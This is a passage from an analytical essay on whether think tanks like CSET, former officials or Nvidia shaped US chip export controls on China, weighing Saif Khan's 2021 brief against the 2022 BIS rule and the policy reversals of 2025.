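Nvidia also invests in AI developers. Sleepy lists a $30 billion investment in OpenAI in February 2026, as well as earlier stakes in Elon Musk's xAI, the French developer Mistral and the start-up Reflection AI. Nvidia is also spending heavily on open models, which anyone can download and which increase demand for chips. These investments give Nvidia allies with a reason to want it to do well, but they don't determine what each ally wants on exports, especially if the ally is short of chips itself.

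In her opening statement, Warren said the only people who disagreed with her about China's military were Huang and friends of his in the administration "who stand to make a lot of money". Some opponents of controls do stand to make money, but others don't and object on principle. Her description doesn't easily fit Rendall and colleagues.

Yandle's bootleggers also care about how a law works in practice. In its November announcement, Nvidia, which had long resisted limits on its sales, says it has confidence in Congress to decide which chips may go to countries of concern, and in what quantities. It also offers its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, for tracking them. If Congress makes location checks compulsory, Nvidia will do better under a rule that accepts Fleet Intelligence than under one that requires landmarks run by somebody else. Under the first rule, AMD and other chipmakers would have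 to build an equivalent.

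## What the evidence shows about influence

Both sides of the chip debate have at some point got what they asked for. CSET's researchers wanted limits on chipmaking machines, and the government imposed them in October 2022. Nvidia wanted to sell the H200 to China, and Trump allowed it in December 2025. Neither case shows that advocacy caused the decision.

### Why influence is hard to prove

Funders tend to pick people who already agree with them. Open Philanthropy chose Jason Matheny to run CSET, and he had sent the Commerce Department a plan for controlling chipmaking machines before the centre was announced, so the grant can't have given him the idea. It paid for working out the details later and probably made him and his colleagues better known. How much that mattered depends on what they would have done without the money, which nobody can observe.

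Officials also choose whom to hire, and a national security adviser who wants tough controls will hire people who have argued for them. According to The Wire China, the recruits from CSET and the National Security Commission on AI were told to start work on equipment controls as early as the presidential transition. Someone senior therefore wanted those controls before the recruits had settled into their jobs. That person may have got the idea from CSET's papers, or may have already wanted the controls and hired their authors for that reason.

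A match between a paper's proposals and a later rule is also weaker evidence of influence than it looks. Saif Khan's January 2021 brief for CSET sets out 13 export-control options, including sub-options, on machines, materials, design software, finished chips and cloud computing. Almost any American rule on Chinese chips would have matched at least one of them.

Testimony doesn't settle how much influence advocates and former officials have, because nearly every witness has a reason to exaggerate it. Think tanks want their funders to believe that their papers matter, and their opponents want the public to believe it too. Former officials like to be credited with shaping policy.

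### Process tracing

Political scientists who study a single decision often use process tracing. They list the rival explanations, work out what evidence each would have left in the record, and look for it. Stephen Van Evera set out the standard tests in the 1990s. In a hoop test, an explanation fails if the evidence it requires is missing, but gains little if that evidence is found. For example, being in another city clears a suspect, but being in town does little to show guilt. Smoking-gun evidence nearly proves an explanation, but its absence proves little.

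The same idea has a simple mathematical form. If A and B are rival explanations and E is a piece of evidence, then

odds of A against B after seeing E = odds before × P(E | A) / P(E | B)

where P(E | A) is the probability of finding E if A is true. Evidence that both explanations predict equally well changes nothing, however striking it is.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that limits on chipmaking machines were 90% likely if CSET's people drove the policy and 60% likely if they didn't, since the first Trump administration was already pressing the Dutch over lithography. Someone who started at even odds that CSET's people drove the policy would move to 1.5 to 1. Now suppose that a ban on AI chips for the whole of China was 20% likely if they drove the policy, because their papers advised against it, and 40% likely otherwise. The odds would fall to 1.5 × 0.2 / 0.4, or 0.75 to 1, slightly below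 where they started. The numbers are arguable, and multiplying them treats the two pieces of evidence as separate when they come from one document. But a critic who counts only the measures that match CSET's advice will overestimate its influence.

### Khan's brief and the October 2022 rule

The fairest test is to compare Khan's January 2021 brief with the rule the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published 21 months later, because he wrote the brief shortly before joining the White House.

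| Subject | Khan's advice, January 2021 | BIS's rule, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips for civilian buyers | Broadly permit exports, but make sellers report who buys | Require a licence for every buyer in China, and refuse most applications |
| Supercomputers | Deny chips to supercomputing bodies | Require a licence for many items bound for any large supercomputer in China |
| Chipmaking machines | Presume denial, ideally at 28 or 16 nanometres and below | Presume denial for factories making logic chips at about 16 nanometres and below |
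| Foreign-owned factories in China | Exempt them, on conditions | Review their applications case by case |
| Foreign staff working in the United States | Keep the limits narrow and the licences quick | Exempt them from the new licences for listed chips and machines |
| Allies | Act with other producing countries, or not at all | Act alone, and switch to joint controls if other countries adopt them |
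| Chips made abroad | Use the foreign direct product rule narrowly, for major risks, when cooperation fails | Apply it to all advanced AI chips bound for China |

Khan's proposals and the BIS rules on chipmaking machines are similar even in their details. Khan had noticed that American, Taiwanese and South Korean companies owned advanced factories in China, and that strictly limiting the technology American employers could share with foreign staff would hurt those employers. BIS allowed for both problems. These details are better evidence of influence than the general idea of restricting machines, because fewer people would have thought of them. However, the affected companies and their governments would also have thought of them.

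BIS's threshold for logic chips also matches one of the two levels Khan preferred. He had projected that Chinese factories would spend $7.5 billion in 2021 on machines below the 28-nanometre line and only $1.1 billion below the 16-nanometre line. BIS chose the 16-nanometre line, which would cost toolmakers less, so its choice is also what we would expect if toolmakers had influence.

The rule's chip controls go against the brief. Khan wrote that broad chip controls "could severely and irreparably harm the U.S. semiconductor industry." BIS expected the controls he had advised against to account for about 1,600 of the 1,700 extra licence applications the whole rule would bring in each year.

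The policy was also tougher than the Commission's advice. In 2021 the Commission wanted to formalize the long-standing practice of keeping China's chip industry two generations behind, according to a Reuters report in The Financial Express, *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*. Eighteen months later Jake Sullivan said a lead of that size was no longer enough.

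But the rule does follow CSET's reasoning in one way the table doesn't show. Matheny and his colleagues had objected that a ban on chips alone would give Chinese designers the customers they lacked. Critics made the same objection in September 2022, when only the letters to Nvidia and AMD were public. In CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, written after the full rule came out, Gregory Allen accepted this logic but argued that the rule met the objection by also restricting the design software, chipmaking machines and machine parts China would need to make its own chips. Someone who had read CSET's papers would have known to do this, but so would many others, since Allen reports that industry experts had been waiting for the rest of the policy.

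### Jacobin's argument

Jacob Davis made the strongest claim for the network's influence in Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023). He argued that longtermists, who give great moral weight to people in the far future, were "key players" in Biden's decision, while noting that many commentators had credited ordinary protectionism and hostility to China. In Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), he wrote that the controls gave "every indication of being carefully directed by" CSET. Effective altruism is a movement, close to longtermism, that tries to calculate how to do the most good.

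Davis's explanation relies on opportunity. CSET's people had written about using export controls to slow China's progress in AI, and then held White House posts in which they could put that into practice. If Khan, Matheny and the others had been outside government in 2022, or had opposed controls, Davis would have been wrong. They were in government and supported controls, so the explanation passes this hoop test, but passing does little to distinguish it from the other explanations.

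He also thought the rule read like a CSET paper because it warned about nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and surveillance. But BIS had an earlier source of its own. In February 2015, before CSET opened in 2019, BIS blacklisted China's National University of Defense Technology because the university's supercomputers were "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". BIS cited the blacklisting notice in the 2022 rule.

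Davis's argument fails in claiming that the rule was "carefully directed." If CSET had directed it, BIS probably would not have banned chip sales to ordinary Chinese companies or acted before the allies did. Davis could reasonably reply that he cared more about the people than the papers, but his claim would then be about a handful of officials, who also answered to Sullivan and Biden.

Members of the movement argued about his article in the comments on *[Linkpost] Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, a post on an effective altruism forum. One commenter rejected most of the article, including the claim that the controls had failed, but agreed that CSET "was a major contributor." This is some evidence of CSET's influence, because people on that forum had some reason to play its role down, but the commenter offered no inside knowledge.

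Others disputed that Eric Schmidt, who chaired the Commission, was a longtermist. One thought he saw AI much as people once saw the nuclear bomb, as a dangerous technology that America should develop before its rivals. If that is right, much of the network had the same security motives as those the commentators called "anti-China elements", and longtermism explains less than Davis thought.

### The rival explanations

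The first Trump administration's measures against Huawei explain the legal method best. In 2019 the government blacklisted the company, but suppliers argued that goods shipped from outside the United States weren't American exports. Allen told The Wire China that the episode was "a humbling experience". In 2020 the administration extended the restrictions to foreign factories. BIS built the 2022 rule on the text of the 2020 change, adding 28 Chinese organisations to the same paragraph under a new footnote. CSET's Khan had cited the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's compliance with the Huawei rule as proof that the method worked.

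The Huawei case doesn't so easily explain the shift from restricting one company to restricting a whole country. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the first Trump administration worked mostly by listing particular companies, while Biden's added controls by technology and country. The first approach could plausibly have led to the second, because company lists are easy to get around. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor business to a consortium backed by the Chinese government. BIS never listed Honor, which could then resume dealings with American firms. An official who saw this might well have decided to stop listing companies, regardless of what CSET wrote.

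CSIS's *Seismic Shift* describes the chip export controls as a combination of tools that officials had mostly used separately. The word "stumbled" in the title of Farrell and Newman's (2023) *How the U.S. Stumbled Into Using Chips as a Weapon Against China* suggests that a master plan was unlikely. Both descriptions are consistent with a government that kept fixing its earlier measures. Neither description identifies who knew how to combine the tools, but CSET's alumni are good candidates.

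Concern about China's military best explains the ban on sales to civilian buyers, which is the policy the network explanation accounts for least well. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling advanced processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres. Allen says shell companies kept buying the chips and the centres kept building world-class machines with them. He concluded that because China deliberately mixes its civilian and military technology, the only realistic way to keep chips from its military was to stop selling them to anyone in China.

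Matheny had used the same 2015 ban as a warning against chip controls, because it pushed China to develop its own processors. The ban could therefore support opposite policies, and the government adopted the policy that fit the military reading. This is evidence against the idea that CSET's interpretation guided the government.

The military explanation has a weakness too. By Allen's account, the rule stopped even an American company from equipping its own data centre in China. A rule aimed only at the army could have made allowances for trusted owners, as BIS did with foreign-owned chip factories, though officials might have feared that the chips would end up elsewhere. The broader ban makes more sense if officials also wanted to limit China's total computing power.

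Members of Congress from both parties welcomed the controls, and Congress had been asking for action since it passed the 2018 export control law. A study for Congress's U.S.-China commission, reported by the South China Morning Post, faulted the agencies for failing to settle which technologies the law covered. This bipartisan support explains why nobody stopped the rule and why Biden's officials kept adding to it, but not what the rule contained. Congress never voted on it, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) wrote that the push to control BIS more tightly came "principally from the White House" under both Trump and Biden.

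President Biden approved the controls, asked for them to be narrow, and wanted his staff to compete aggressively with China. Without his approval there would have been no rule, so his wishes counted for more than anyone else's. But many different rules would have fitted his instructions, including the one Khan proposed in 2021, so his staff had wide discretion over the rule's content.

These explanations mostly account for different parts of the decision. CSET's alumni probably had the most effect on which machines the rule covered and how quickly a workable text was ready. Concern about the military and Sullivan's wish for the largest possible lead better explain the chip ban. A dated draft showing who first wrote the ban into the plan could overturn that judgement, but none has appeared in the published reporting.

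### What wider research has found

Studies of a single famous decision are biased because people study the campaigns that worked. Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues avoided this bias in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) by asking lobbyists what they had most recently been working on, which gave them 98 issues, many obscure. They then interviewed more than 300 people involved and followed each issue between 1999 and 2002.

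About 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy at all. Each side's money and other resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. One reason is that rich and poor groups are usually on the same side, as Microsoft and a small advocacy group were over the AI OVERWATCH Act. Another is that existing policy already reflects past fights, including those that rich groups won.

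Baumgartner's study found that the main advantage lay with those defending existing policy. That fits the chip bills, none of which had become law by 5 December 2026, but it fits export rules poorly. Once BIS had published its controls in 2022, their supporters were defending existing policy and should have had the advantage, yet they lost repeatedly in 2025. A bill can fail in committee, on the floor or at the president's desk, whereas a president can change licensing policy by instructing BIS. The study mostly covered issues that went through Congress, so it probably understates how quickly influence can take effect or disappear when one person decides.

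Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They asked how AI companies might capture American regulation, meaning bend it to serve private interests over public ones.

| Channel of industry influence | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
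| Managing information | 9 |
| Status and prestige | 7 |
| The media | 7 |

These counts reflect the beliefs of a small group of experts chosen by the researchers. They show where informed people think influence happens, but they don't measure how much of it there is. The study covered only industry, so its results can't show whether companies have more influence than foundations do. The experts worried mainly about weak regulation or none, which is closer to what Nvidia wants than to what Anthropic wants, at least on exports.

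The evidence on the research channel is firmer. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent 2024 article on AI policy had ties to companies that the article didn't disclose. This is evidence about access to the debate, but it doesn't show what officials did with the article.

Network analysis, which maps who funds, employs or signs letters with whom, has a similar limit. A map of the groups that support chip controls would put Open Philanthropy's grantees close together and CSET near the middle. The ties between these organisations would look much the same in 2022 and 2025, although policy moved in opposite directions in those two years. Such a map would be more useful if it included government posts and dates, so that analysts could check whether decisions changed when people moved between posts.

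Some researchers now use language models to simulate the people involved in policymaking. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, built a system from 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses that predicts whom a policy will help or harm, not who brought it about. The simulated lobbying was also unconvincing. Models adopted an action 35.5% of the time when a partner argued for it, but 40.5% of the time when it was simply listed as an option. In another test, simulated versions of Nvidia and Microsoft proposed a partnership, but the records showed only that each had contributed separately to a federal programme.

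### What the defeats of 2025 add

Advocates' failures are useful evidence of their influence because nobody is tempted to claim credit for them. In 2025 the government dropped the diffusion rule, let Nvidia sell the H20 after first restricting it, kept the GAIN AI Act out of the defence bill and agreed to H200 sales. Most of the former officials and think tanks that took a public position opposed these decisions, though ITIF had criticised the H20 restriction and welcomed wider sales outside China. The losses were large, and according to IST, some researchers estimated that the H200 policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million of the chips.

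The supporters of controls had more papers, better data on smuggling and more famous names in 2025 than in 2021, so expertise and reputation weren't enough. By 2025, a different president was in office and the people who had run chip policy from inside the White House were gone. Because both changes happened at once, it is hard to tell which mattered more.

The restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip is partial evidence of how much policy depends on who holds staff jobs. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted the chip, which the Biden administration had left alone, as the Institute for Progress had proposed. Khan, Chhabra and Buchanan had already left government by then. Three months later, with much the same people still outside government, the administration reversed the restriction. In the meantime, China had restricted rare earths and Jensen Huang had met Trump. This suggests that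 the president's priorities mattered more than staffing, although former officials might have slowed or limited the reversal had they still been in government.

Leaders also faced different questions in the two periods. In 2021 Sullivan and Biden already wanted to hold China back and needed to know which machines to restrict and which legal tools to use. Few people could answer, and CSET had hired several of them. In 2025 Trump was deciding whether holding China back mattered more than rare earths or a share of Nvidia's revenue, and a lithography expert has no special authority on that question. Expert networks seem to matter most when a leader has chosen a goal but no one has worked out how to reach it.

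By the same standard, Nvidia's wins in 2025 are not proof of influence, because the company also faced the October 2023 rule that banned its redesigned chips, the April 2025 restriction and the remote-access rule of November 2026. Even on the H200, according to Huang's sworn account, he was bargaining over the price of a sale that Trump already liked. Huang had access to the president that no think tank had, but he too did best when Trump was already inclined to agree with him.

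Expert proposals can also take years to become policy. In January 2021, Khan listed controls on large purchases of cloud computing among 13 options. He warned that a Chinese company could set up a shell company in the United States and rent the chips it couldn't buy. He then spent almost four years in government. The Biden administration addressed rented computing power only at the end of its term, in parts of the diffusion rule that the next administration never enforced. BIS acted only in November 2026, with its remote-access rule, when Khan had been out of government for nearly two years and the Megaspeed scandal was in the news.
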